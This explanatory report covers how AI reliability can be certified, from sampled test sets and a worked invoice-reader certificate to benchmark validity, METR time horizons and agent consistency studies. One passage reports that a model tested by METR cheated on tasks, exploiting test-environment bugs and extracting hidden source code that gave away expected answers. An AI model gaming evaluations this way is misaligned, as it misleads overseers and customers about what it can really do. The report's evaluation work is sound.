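TÜV AUSTRIA's certificate confirms that a system meets the catalogue's own requirements. Schweighofer and colleagues say that their scheme is not accredited and is not the formal assessment that the AI Act requires.

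### Why not use a standard test set?

Nessler and colleagues want testers to draw the cases for certification after training has ended. A fixed public set would be cheaper than a new sample for every audit and would make competing products easy to compare, but they call using one for certification a fallacy. Once a valuable certificate depends on a particular set, nobody can rule out that some of it has influenced the training, even if only through what the engineers remember. Nessler and colleagues don't object to researchers using fixed sets to compare training methods.

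Information can leak between training and test data by accident. Schweighofer and colleagues describe the first version of a well-known model for detecting pneumonia, whose developers randomly split 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients into training and validation data. The same patients appeared in both, so the model could recognise the patient instead of the disease. A later version that took the patients into account had worse results. An invoice reader could similarly score higher if the test invoices came from suppliers whose layouts it had learned. That score would be fair for a customer who will keep using those suppliers, but misleading for a customer with different ones.

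Besides costing money, fresh samples make products harder to compare, because two products tested in different months face different cases. A reasonable compromise is to draw one new sample, keep it secret, run all the competing products on it at the same time and never use it for another certificate.

### Building a category from its features

A firm that already receives invoices can draw a sample from its files, but the makers of a driverless train have no such files before the train has run. Wiesbrock proposes that they build a statistical model of the conditions the train will meet and draw test cases from it. He calls the model a probabilistically extended ontology, an organised list of the things that can occur, with their probabilities.

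For the railway, his list includes the weather, the track, signals, roads that cross the line, stations, woods and vehicles. Each has features with a few possible values. For example, a stretch of track has three to seven sections, each short or long, curved or nearly straight, and bending left or right.

The modeller then looks up how often each value occurs. Weather services publish figures for rain and fog, and railway institutes may have them for types of line. In Wiesbrock's illustration, 10% of lines are urban and 40% carry freight. But features depend on one another. High-speed lines have gentler curves than urban ones, and it does not snow on warm days. A table with the probability of every combination would be far too large to fill in or maintain.

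Wiesbrock therefore asks only for the frequency of each condition and a simple description of each dependency. An algorithm then finds a joint distribution that keeps all the frequencies and follows the dependencies as closely as possible. Suppose it is cold 30% of the time and snows 5% of the time. If the two were independent, 1.5% of the test cases would have snow on cold days and 3.5% would have snow on warm days. Adding the rule that it snows only on cold days moves all 5% to cold days, so a sixth of the cold cases have snow.

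A computer then draws combinations according to their probabilities and fills in the details. A vehicle whose speed is "fast", meaning 50 to 150 kilometres an hour, might get a speed of 87. A simulator can turn each description into images for the obstacle detector.

The modeller also has to decide how finely to divide the features. According to Wiesbrock's "uniformity hypothesis", the modeller should stop when the system's failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each class. If a detector misses people in dark coats more often than people in light ones, "person on the track" is still too coarse. Wiesbrock's rule resembles James Beebe's rule for belief-forming processes, which failed because it allowed "cases that succeeded" as a class. Wiesbrock's rule avoids that problem because it defines classes by features of the scene.

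But a modeller cannot know in advance which features affect the failure rate, and Wiesbrock admits that hardly anyone could carry out such a refinement systematically with realistic resources. He argues that a rough model is better than none, and cites some of his earlier experiments, in which even rough statistical models did much better than techniques that cover combinations regardless of how often they occur. A research project called AI-LOK used a simple version of the railway model to create test cases for an object detector. The method has not yet had an in-depth trial on a real AI system with a comparison to conventional testing.

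### A worked example: the invoice reader

In this example with invented figures, a firm receives 1,000 invoices a day and wants software to read the supplier, bank account and total on each. A misread invoice costs €20 on average to correct. The firm is willing to lose €600 a day to these errors, so it can accept 30 misread invoices in 1,000, which sets the reliability threshold at 97%.

| Kind of invoice | Share of use | Reliability | Misread per day |
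|---|---|---|---|
| Typed files | 70% | 99.2% | 5.6 |
| Phone photographs of printed invoices | 25% | 96% | 10 |
| Handwritten invoices | 5% | 70% | 15 |
| All | 100% | 96.9% | 30.6 |

The invoice reader narrowly fails. Handwritten invoices are a twentieth of the total but cause about half of the errors, so the supplier proposes to exclude them. It could also exclude photographed invoices and advertise an even higher reliability figure. To compare these options, suppose a clerk can enter an invoice by hand without mistakes for €2.

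| Category | Share of use covered | Reliability | Misread per day | Entered by clerks | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All invoices | 100% | 96.9% | 30.6 | 0 | €612 |
| Typed files and photographs | 95% | 98.4% | 15.6 | 50 | €412 |
| Typed files only | 70% | 99.2% | 5.6 | 300 | €712 |

The category with the highest reliability costs the firm the most. The costs also give a reason to exclude handwritten invoices that does not depend on reaching 97%. A misread invoice costs €20 and a clerk costs €2 per invoice, so the software saves money only on kinds of invoice where it misreads fewer than one in ten. It misreads three in ten handwritten invoices but fewer than one in ten photographed ones.

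The supplier still chose the category after seeing the results, so the certifier needs a new sample to confirm the results. The certifier also sets separate minimums of 98% for typed files and 94% for photographs. The minimum for photographs is higher than the firm's break-even point of 90% because small suppliers send most of the photographs, and they are also harmed when a payment goes to the wrong account.

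### When to stop testing

The zero-failure tests described earlier often reject good systems. Wiesbrock's rule for ending a test limits both kinds of wrong verdict. The certifier chooses the highest acceptable failure rate, p₀, and a lower rate, p, that a good system should achieve (he suggests about half of p₀). The number of cases needed is

n ≥ (a√(p(1 − p)) + b√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² ÷ (p₀ − p)²

where a depends on the accepted chance of failing a good system and b on the accepted chance of passing a bad one. If both chances are 5%, a and b are both 1.645. For the photographs, p₀ is 6% and p is 4%, the rate seen so far, which gives 1,271 cases. For typed files, with 2% and 0.8%, it gives 986.

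In a simple random sample of typed files and photographs, only about 26% would be photographs, so the certifier would need over 4,800 invoices to get 1,271 photographs. Nessler and colleagues allow testers to draw more cases from critical regions if they adjust the calculation to match. The certifier can draw 1,000 typed files and 1,300 photographs at random from the firm's records, then weight the two results 70 to 25.

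A test can also end earlier if the results are clear. *Token Complexity of Certifying Stochastic-Oracle Reliability* (2026) uses a sequential test, in which the tester checks the evidence after every case, to limit the number of tokens (the units of text a language model processes). With the same limits for photographs, the test works like a running score in which the reader gains one point for each photograph it gets right and loses about 19 for each it gets wrong. It passes at 140 points and fails at minus 140.

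If the system's true failure rate is 4%, this test takes about 660 photographs on average, roughly half as many as the fixed test. The tester has to adopt the stopping rule in advance, because someone who stops an ordinary test whenever the results look good will pass too many bad systems. A shorter test also gives the tester fewer cases in which to find weak spots.

Suppose the certifier runs the full test. The reader gets 992 of the 1,000 typed files and 1,248 of the 1,300 photographs right, which matches the earlier rates. The certifier had listed creased paper as a feature that might matter. Of the 52 misread photographs, 33 are among the 325 that show creased paper, and 19 are among the other 975. The reader is about 90% reliable on photographs of creased paper and 98% on the others, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

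Reliability therefore varies within the category "photographs". The firm's own mix of photographs meets the 94% minimum, but the mix from a building company whose drivers photograph papers they have carried in their pockets might not. Reliability would drop below 94% if more than half of the photographs showed creased paper, and the certificate can state that limit.

### Testing the filter as well

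Excluding handwriting has no effect unless something keeps handwritten pages away from the reader. The supplier adds a filter that sends them to a clerk. If one handwritten page in ten slips through, the reader gets 955 pages out of every 1,000, and its reliability is

(0.70 × 99.2% + 0.25 × 96% + 0.005 × 70%) ÷ 0.955 = 98.2%

The filter hardly affects the verdict. Even if it let through 95% of the handwriting, the reliability would still be just above 97%, and the supplier could sell a nearly useless filter with a valid certificate. The certifier therefore has to test the filter separately and limit the share of handwriting it lets through. The certifier should also limit the share of typed files and photographs it rejects, because rejecting 2% of them gives the clerks another 19 pages a day.

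The mistakes Schweighofer and colleagues have found in audits include not evaluating such input checks in isolation and not recording when the fallback took over. Without that record, errors are harder to trace.

The certificate could look like this:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| System | Invoice reader 4.2 with page filter 1.3 |
| Task | Read the supplier, bank account and total on one invoice |
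| Success | All three match what two clerks entered independently |
| Category | Typed files and phone photographs of printed invoices sent to the firm's accounts office |
| Sample | 1,000 typed files and 1,300 photographs, drawn at random from the firm's records for the three months after training ended, and weighted 70 to 25 |
| Share of use covered | 95% |
| Reliability in the category | 98.4% (at least 97.9% with 95% confidence), against a threshold of 97% |
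| Reliability with the filter in use | 98.2% |
| Subgroup minimums | Typed files: 99.2%, minimum 98%. Photographs: 96%, minimum 94% |
| Known weakness | About 90% on photographs of creased paper. The certificate does not apply if these make up more than half of the photographs |
| Exclusion | Handwritten invoices, 5% of use, which clerks enter by hand |
| How the filter performs | Let through 30 of 300 handwritten pages (limit 15%) and turned away 2% of typed files and photographs (limit 3%) |
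| Extra safeguard | A clerk confirms every total above €5,000 |
| Monthly check | Clerks check 300 randomly chosen readings |
| Retest | If the reader or filter changes, if more than half of the accepted pages are photographs, if the monthly check finds more than 10 errors, if a new language or type of document arrives, or after 12 months |

This certificate applies to one firm. Another customer with similar invoices could reuse the rates for typed files and photographs, but it would have to substitute its own share of each.

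### How well can software recognise inputs outside the category?

Handwriting is easy to exclude because the supplier knows what to look for and can train the filter on examples. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) mentions other easy cases, such as a photograph taken in complete darkness or a cake recipe sent to a chatbot that fixes internet connections. Unexpected inputs are harder to filter out. Researchers call the general task of detecting unwanted inputs out-of-distribution detection, and the results depend heavily on how much those inputs differ from the intended ones.

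In a 2017 study, Shiyu Liang and colleagues set detectors to accept 95% of the images that belonged to an image classifier's category. At that setting, an existing method also accepted 34.7% of the images from another collection, while their improved method accepted 4.3%. They had tuned their method using examples of out-of-scope images, which a supplier may not have for unexpected inputs.

Even with a miss rate of 4.3%, such a detector would be awkward for the invoice firm. Each day it would send the clerks about 48 of the 50 handwritten pages, but also 5% of the other 950, or about 48 more. Half the pages the clerks received would be ones the software could have handled.

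Similar-looking inputs are harder to separate. In 2021 Stanislav Fort and colleagues tested methods for separating two collections of small photographs that look alike but show different kinds of object. The best earlier method scored 0.85 on the scale used for the sepsis model, where guessing scores 0.5. Using a large pre-trained model raised the score to more than 0.96. On DNA sequences from unfamiliar bacteria, the score rose only from 0.66 to 0.77. These studies are several years old, and current systems may well do better.

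Schweighofer and colleagues define an out-of-scope input as one that is very improbable in the intended application. The definition is sensible, but a program cannot always estimate that probability. In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image was. The models assigned higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to the kind of image they were trained on. Improbable inputs are also not always difficult. For example, an invoice on pink paper may be very rare but easy to read.

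For these reasons, the catalogue requires developers to describe the unwanted inputs they expect, collect test data for each kind, and measure how often the detector catches them. This gives a useful detection rate for each kind they describe, but none for inputs that nobody anticipated. In the example, the clerks have to find those through the monthly check, because it covers randomly chosen readings whether or not the filter flagged them.

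### When the inputs change

A certificate can become out of date even when the software stays the same, because its inputs can change. Nessler and colleagues called such changes an unsolved problem for certification in 2023, and Schweighofer and colleagues still listed them among the hardest open questions in 2025.

Some changes affect only the mix of inputs. The invoice reader's reliability in its category is 99.2% minus 3.2 percentage points times the share of photographs. That share is now about 26% and would have to reach 69% before reliability dropped below 97%. The certificate requires a retest at 50%, which leaves some room for error. The firm can monitor the share of photographs without checking any answers.

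Schweighofer and colleagues give a general limit for such changes. If the right answer for each input stays the same, a system's failure rate cannot change by more than the distance between the old and new distributions of inputs. For a change in the mix, this distance is the total share that moves from some kinds of input to others. Suppose the firm used the reader for everything, and handwriting rose from 5% to 10% while typed files fell from 70% to 65%. The distance would be five percentage points, so the failure rate could rise by at most five points, though in this case it would rise by about 1.5.

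The limit is reassuring only if the distance includes every relevant change. A count of typed files and photographs misses changes within each kind, such as suppliers switching to a new layout or sending more photographs of creased paper. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest having a neural network summarise the inputs and then testing the summaries for differences. This can reveal a change, but someone still has to check a sample of answers to find out whether the change is harmful.

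Monitoring the inputs also fails if the right answers change. If a new tax rule changes which total the firm has to pay, the invoices may look the same while the reader picks the wrong total. The monthly check would catch this. At 98.2% reliability, more than 10 errors in 300 readings would occur by chance in only about 2% of months. If reliability fell to 95%, the check would raise an alarm in almost nine months out of ten. A fall to just under 97% would take much longer to detect.

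The usual remedy is to retrain the model, but the old test results do not apply to the new version. A supplier that keeps retraining and retesting will eventually pass by luck, as will one that tests enough categories.

Schweighofer and colleagues recommend dividing the accepted chance of passing an inadequate version, such as 5%, among the planned versions. For example, the first version could get an allowance of 2% and the next three 1% each. If a version passes, its allowance is added to the next version's, so the second would be tested at 3%. If the second then failed, the third would be tested at only its own 1%. A version with a smaller allowance needs stronger evidence to pass.

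### Domains that nobody can list

The most serious objection to these methods is that many applications have no known distribution of inputs. Sampling works for invoices because the firm has them on file. A robot that helps people at home could encounter almost anything, and before its release there are no records of its encounters to sample.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue, suggests dividing the application domain into a grid where possible and checking whether each cell contains data. But six features with five values each give 15,625 cells, and one test case in a cell provides almost no evidence of reliability there. According to the guideline, such a review can never be conclusive for an open-ended application, and developers should have a plan for handling new situations during operation, such as logging them.

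However, a certifier often doesn't need the exact distribution. If nobody knew how many photographs the invoice firm would receive, the certifier could calculate the reader's reliability for a range of shares. It would be 98.9% with 10% photographs and 97.3% with 60%, so the reader would pass anywhere in between. When the verdict does change within the plausible range, the certifier can approve a limited trial and use the trial's records to decide.

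This works only for features that someone has thought of. To avoid overclaiming, a household robot's certificate may have to cover only a few tasks in homes like those in the trial.

### Rare disasters and deliberate attacks

An average can also hide rare but terrible failures. In one of Wiesbrock's examples, a train's detection system must fail to detect no more than one in 100 million people on the track. It misses one in ten billion people with light skin and one in 50 million people with dark skin. If the groups are equally large, the average is almost exactly at the limit, although people with dark skin are 200 times as likely to be missed. Wiesbrock proposes applying the limit to each group, using test cases that reflect the conditions in which members of that group appear.

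Demonstrating a failure rate of one in 100 million even once would take about 300 million cases without a failure, so Wiesbrock recommends simulation. Nessler and colleagues allow artificial cases for only part of a test, and only with a strong mathematical justification, because a simulation usually differs at least slightly from reality. When failures are this rare, even a slight difference could matter more than everything the test measured. A simulated test can find weaknesses, but it cannot support a claim of such a low rate unless someone has shown that the simulated failures match real ones.

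Often a safeguard is more practical than a larger test. If the invoice reader misplaced a decimal point in one invoice in 2,000 and each mistake cost €10,000, the firm would lose an average of €5 per invoice, many times the cost of all the ordinary errors combined. The test could easily include none of these costly mistakes. Having a clerk confirm every large total limits the damage however often they occur.

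Random samples also reveal little about deliberate attacks. Nessler and colleagues point out that manipulated inputs usually do not come from the distribution that the certifier samples. A fraudster may design an invoice to make the software read the wrong bank account, even if the software makes that mistake on only one in a thousand ordinary invoices. Testers have to look for such weaknesses directly, and the certificate should report their attempts separately from the reliability figure.

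### Keeping the supplier from choosing an easy category

All these methods start from a description that the supplier usually writes, and even a precise description can favor the supplier. For example, a supplier could define its category as "typed invoices in the ten most common layouts" and pass a properly conducted random test.

The certifier can make this harder by drawing the sample from all of the customer's cases before any exclusions. It then knows the share of use covered and can see what the supplier left out. It can also refuse any exclusion whose cases nobody can recognise before the system answers, and require a plan for handling the excluded cases. Excluding handwriting meets these conditions. Limiting the category to "invoices in common layouts" might meet them too, but the customer would see from the share of use covered and the cost of the clerks how little the software did.

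Wiesbrock suggests that the supplier and the customer agree on the model of the domain beforehand and treat it as part of the system's requirements. A large railway company has the expertise to negotiate this, but a small firm buying an invoice reader probably does not, so the certifier may be the only one in a position to object to the supplier's model. The supplier usually pays the certifier, though, so the certificate should give enough detail about the sample and the exclusions for a competitor or a dissatisfied customer to repeat the test.

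## How should categories be set for general-purpose models and agents?

A general-purpose model lacks the invoice reader's single task and its customer's file of past cases for testing. The same model may draft a tenancy agreement and repair a web server, and its maker has no list of what customers will ask for next month. Setting categories for agents is even harder, because one instruction can lead to hundreds of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next.

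Overall reliability is a weighted sum of the reliability on each kind of case. For a general-purpose model, nobody knows the weights, because users keep inventing uses. Nobody has measured the reliability for most of those uses either. Developers publish benchmark scores instead, and many benchmarks have names that sound like task categories, such as "reasoning" or "coding".

### What a benchmark's name covers

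Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked whether language model benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure. Their 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks from papers at six leading conferences up to 2024. For each benchmark, they looked separately at the phenomenon it was supposed to measure, the task and the scoring. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school word problems, and an answer is marked correct only if it exactly matches the key.

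| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Drew at least some tasks at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were for phenomena with no agreed meaning, such as "harmlessness". That leaves about 41% of all benchmarks with a widely agreed definition.

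The 17.1% is probably the most worrying figure for a reliability claim. If a team used whatever questions were easy to find, a score of 90% describes only those questions, and no formula can tell us how much the score on other questions is likely to differ. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a school mathematics competition. It bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, and a high score is poor evidence about problems with awkward numbers.

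The review does not cover the newest agent benchmarks, and its judgments are partly subjective. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Tests grouped under a loose category name can differ greatly in difficulty. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, the same model can score above 90% on some tests labelled "reasoning" and below 15% on more demanding ones. A developer who averaged two such tests could report almost any figure between the two scores by changing how each test is weighted.

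### The software around the model

A model needs other software, known as a harness or scaffold, to call tools, keep notes and carry out its decisions. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a different harness could give the same agent a very different reliability profile.

Suppose a model completes 60% of a set of tasks with a standard harness and 95% of the same tasks with a harness its developer designed to help it keep track of long tasks.

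The 60% figure is better for comparing models from different companies, because the standard harness is not tailored to any one company's product. The 95% figure is more relevant to a customer who plans to use the developer's harness. Neither figure was measured on a harness that a customer builds independently, and the agent could score below 60% there. Anyone stating an agent's reliability therefore has to name the harness as well as the model.

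### How long a task can a model handle?

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It has models attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the results. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, the curve is

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b × ln(h ÷ t)

where h is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A horizon of five hours does not mean that the model can do everything a person can do in five hours.

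Few buyers would accept a 50% success rate. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 at the same success rates as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. The table's rows for 90% and 99% are extrapolated from the two curves.

| Success rate required | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
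|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 25 min | 27 min |
| 90% (extended) | 9 min | 7 min |
| 99% (extended) | 29 seconds | 7 seconds |

Claude's horizon is twice as long as GPT-5's at 50% reliability and about the same at 80%. At 90%, GPT-5's is longer, but the difference is well within the measurement error, and nobody should certify anything on the basis of the 90% figures. Still, a buyer who needs 99% reliability cannot use the 50% horizon to choose between models.

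The set of tasks matters too. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's chart put GPT-5's time horizon at about three hours after METR revised its tasks. For the newer Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. Lee explains that the upper limit was hard to find because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set.

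The success criterion made an even larger difference in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same harness. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

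| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these measurements robust. The second interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks.

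Counting cheating as failure is the natural choice for a reliability claim, because a customer who asks for a working program and gets one that only fools the tests does not have what they asked for. But a model that could have done the task honestly may get a low score on this basis, so the score is a poor guide to what the model can do. The rate of cheating can also depend on the instructions in the harness, according to METR, so a customer with different instructions might see more or less of it.

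The horizon also varies with the kind of work. In July 2025, METR estimated the best models' horizon across several fields at an hour or more on many coding and reasoning benchmarks, but only about two minutes on tests of operating a computer through its screen. These figures are old, but performance is still uneven. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues in November 2026, presents METR's latest evaluation. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the evaluation added longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that requires judgment. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people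 did.

Dividing an agent's tasks by whether a program can check the result is therefore promising. A certifier can usually tell in advance which tasks have such a check. The division also matters to users, because mistakes are harder to notice on the tasks where models do worse.

### Agents that succeed only some of the time

The first section compared agent X, which always completes the same 80 tasks out of 100, with agent Y, which has an 80% chance of completing each one. Their consistency scores were 1 and 0.36. If a customer runs each task five times, X succeeds every time on 80% of the tasks and never on the rest. Y succeeds every time on only 33% of the tasks (0.8⁵), but at least once on 99.97%.

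If a program can recognise a correct result, a firm may prefer Y, because the firm can rerun Y after a failure. If nobody can check the results, X is easier to use safely, as long as someone finds out which 20 tasks it fails on and avoids using it for them.

Consistency is one of four dimensions that Rabanser and colleagues measured. The others are robustness (how well an agent copes with changes in its instructions or surroundings), predictability (how well its stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how often it breaks a rule and how bad the consequences are). They tested OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require browsing the web and working with files. In τ-bench, the agent deals with a simulated airline's customers and can change bookings or issue refunds.

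The researchers ran each task five times, reworded each instruction in five ways and changed the format of the tools' output. In one set of runs, they also made tools fail with a probability of 20%. Most models handled tool failures and format changes well. Rewording caused more trouble, and some models were much more sensitive to it than others. The agents tended to take similar actions across runs, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

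Newer models were better at estimating their average chance of success. On GAIA, however, their confidence was no better than before at distinguishing the tasks they completed from those they failed, and for some of the latest models it was worse. A firm needs an agent that can make this distinction if it wants the agent to hand doubtful cases to staff.

Outcome consistency was low in every model, even though the formula slightly overstates it. With five runs per task, chance makes some tasks look more consistent than they are, so an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task gets an average score of 0.2 instead of 0, and agent Y gets about 0.49 instead of 0.36.

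An agent can have a higher robustness score than another but be worse at the job. The score is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the ordinary success rate, capped at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 60% when users reword their requests scores 0.75, while one that stays at 40% scores 1. A certifier could instead include rewordings and tool faults in the category, in the proportions the customer expects, and report the success rate.

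Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24. When they excluded those 24 tasks, accuracy rose markedly and the agents' confidence matched their results better. An agent that correctly solves a task with a wrong answer key looks mistaken and overconfident. A certifier therefore has to check that a competent agent could pass a benchmark before deciding whether it represents the right kind of work.

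The study covered a small part of what agents do and used one harness for each benchmark. Reliability improved moderately with newer models on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA, so one benchmark is not a safe measure of agents in general.

### From tested questions to similar ones

One way for a certifier to draw conclusions about untested tasks is to treat the test questions as a sample from a larger set. The certifier then estimates accuracy across that set, which Keller and colleagues call generalized accuracy. This aim affects how the certifier should spend a testing budget.

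Suppose the budget allows 300 runs. The certifier can test the agent on 300 tasks once each or on 60 tasks five times each. The table shows the standard error, in percentage points, of the resulting estimate of the agent's success rate on all tasks of the same kind.

| Test | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| 300 tasks, once each | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 60 tasks, five times each | 5.2 | 2.3 |

X always gets the same result on a given task, so repeating the task gives no new information about it. The 60-task test would show exactly how X does on those 60 tasks, but much less about how it does on others. New tasks are therefore always at least as good as repeated runs for estimating the average, and repeated runs are worth doing only if the certifier wants to know how consistent the agent is. With only the 26 valid tasks in τ-bench, the standard error for an agent like X would be almost eight points,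 however often the testers ran them.

Keller and colleagues recommend a more refined method, the generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability and each question a difficulty, and

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

The method assumes that the questions' difficulties follow a bell curve, estimates the curve from the answers, and calculates the AI model's average success rate over all the questions the curve describes. When its assumptions hold, this gives a smaller margin of error than simple averaging. NIST's *New Report* uses a test of 22 language models to show that two models can differ clearly on a fixed set of questions even though the evidence doesn't establish which would do better on similar questions.

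The method can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The models averaged about 83% on two tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, one with questions about small tables of penguin data and the other about whether an argument is logically valid. On the penguin task, more of the variation was between questions, and the models were more consistent on each question than on the logic task. The penguin task is therefore somewhat more like agent X's work, and a certifier would have a better chance of identifying its hard questions and defining a narrower category that excludes them.

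People may not be good at guessing which questions are difficult for a language model. NIST found that the question writers' difficulty labels on the GPQA-Diamond benchmark were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for language models. A model might therefore be unreliable in a category that sounds safe, such as "questions that an undergraduate could answer".

These calculations apply only to questions like those in the test. Most benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review do not use questions chosen at random from a defined set, so it is unclear which other questions count as similar. A narrow margin of error on GPQA-Diamond does not guarantee that a model is reliable when giving legal advice.

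### From tested abilities to new tasks

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents ADeLe, a method for predicting success on tasks that are not much like the tested ones. ADeLe uses 18 scales to rate what a question demands of whoever answers it. The scales include logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the social sciences, and each runs from 0 to 5 or more. For example, in a well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves the marble while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. This puzzle may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

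A language model used written rules to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and people checked a sample of the ratings. Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it gets half of the questions right, counting only questions that demand no higher level on any other scale.

The ratings also show that some benchmark names are misleading. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on nearly all the other scales. Several tests of reasoning about time had such a narrow range of difficulty that they would barely distinguish a good model from an excellent one.

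One of the scales measures volume. If an exercise has ten simple additions and all ten must be right, a model that gets 99% of additions right will fail almost 10% of the exercises. Those failures don't show that the model has trouble with harder arithmetic.

Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical program to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, using the 18 ratings and a rating of how easy the answer is to guess. The table gives the program's scores on the scale used for the sepsis model, where random guessing scores 0.5.

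| Questions to predict | Average for 15 models | GPT-4o | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks the program had seen | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

A language model trained to predict success directly from the text of each question did as well on familiar tasks as predictions based on the questions' demands, but its score dropped to 0.69 on new benchmarks. Describing questions by their demands therefore seems to generalize better to new kinds of work, although predictions for o1, the most accurate model in the study, got much worse.

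The predicted probabilities were off by about one percentage point on average for familiar tasks and about four for new benchmarks. Predictions with a four-point error can help a buyer discard unsuitable models, but they are not precise enough to show that a system meets a 97% threshold.

Microsoft's article describes the method as about 88% accurate on new tasks for models like GPT-4o. The nearest figure for GPT-4o in the preprint is the 0.88 for familiar tasks, which measures how well the program ranks questions, not the share of its predictions that were correct. If Microsoft's claim comes from that figure, it overstates how well the method works on new tasks. Any accuracy figure should also be compared with 71%, the share of questions GPT-4o answered correctly, because a program that always predicted success would have been right that often.

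The preprint covers only text questions and older models, none working as agents, and few of its questions are above level 5. An ability score is the level at which a model succeeds half the time, so, like METR's 50% horizon, it gives little information about the level at which the model succeeds 95% of the time. However, the demand levels could serve as the groups for multicalibration, which would make the predicted probabilities more accurate for each kind of demand.

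### What should a certifier certify?

The most cautious policy is to certify only specific applications, never the model itself. A certifier can then use a written sampling procedure like the one for invoices. NIST (2026) has proposed TEVV-Athlon, a framework that assessors can adapt to specific applications, including agents.

METR's work on Claude Opus 5.5 had a similarly specific aim. In September, METR (2026) asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR chose five tasks relevant to these two questions. It did not give the model a general grade or assess whether the model met any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

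An application category for an agent needs more detail than one for an invoice reader. Pan and colleagues suggest giving an agent a written procedure like a human operator's, which lists the tools and targets it may use, the actions it may not take, when it must stop or ask for help, and which actions a person must confirm. A tester can reproduce all of these conditions. The category should also state whether anyone reviews the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it runs on its own.

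If a second agent reviews the first one's work, the certifier has to test the two together. Suppose the first agent makes a mistake in 10% of cases and the second overlooks 10% of mistakes. If their failures were independent, only 1% of cases would end in an undetected mistake. But Pan and colleagues cite evidence that agents built on the same model tend to fail together. If the second agent overlooked half of the first one's mistakes, 5% of cases would end in an undetected mistake.

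The main objection to certifying applications is the amount of testing required. A firm with 20 uses for one model would need 5,980 test cases in total to show 99% reliability in each use, even if the model never made a mistake. If the supplier replaced the model four times a year, the firm would need almost 24,000 cases a year. The certificates also wouldn't cover new uses that employees found after the testing.

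Shared testing could lower the cost. In July 2026 NIST announced a program that lets researchers and experts in a field contribute test data. NIST keeps the data hidden from developers, tests leading models on them and gives the contributors the results, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Through such a program, a group of hospitals or insurers could pay once for a test set that resembles their work, though each would still have to test its own harness.

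The evidence for ADeLe does not yet support certifying a model by its ability profile, although this would be much cheaper because one set of tests would serve every use. ADeLe's predictions are least accurate for unfamiliar work, where a buyer most needs them, and nobody can derive a success rate for a month of agent work from a profile based on text questions.

A profile is more useful for deciding what to test. Suppose a firm is considering 50 uses that each require 95% reliability, and the profile predicts less than 80% for 30 of them. With an average error of four points, few of those 30 are likely to pass, although the error for a single use could be much larger. The firm could test the other 20 first and save at least 1,770 test cases (59 for each use it put off).

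Some would go further and reject any general claim about the reliability of a general-purpose model. This seems right for a single figure. "This model is 95% reliable" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the tasks and how often each occurs, and for a model with millions of users those frequencies change from month to month. Even from an accurate average over all users, an accountant would learn little about how reliably the model does accounting.

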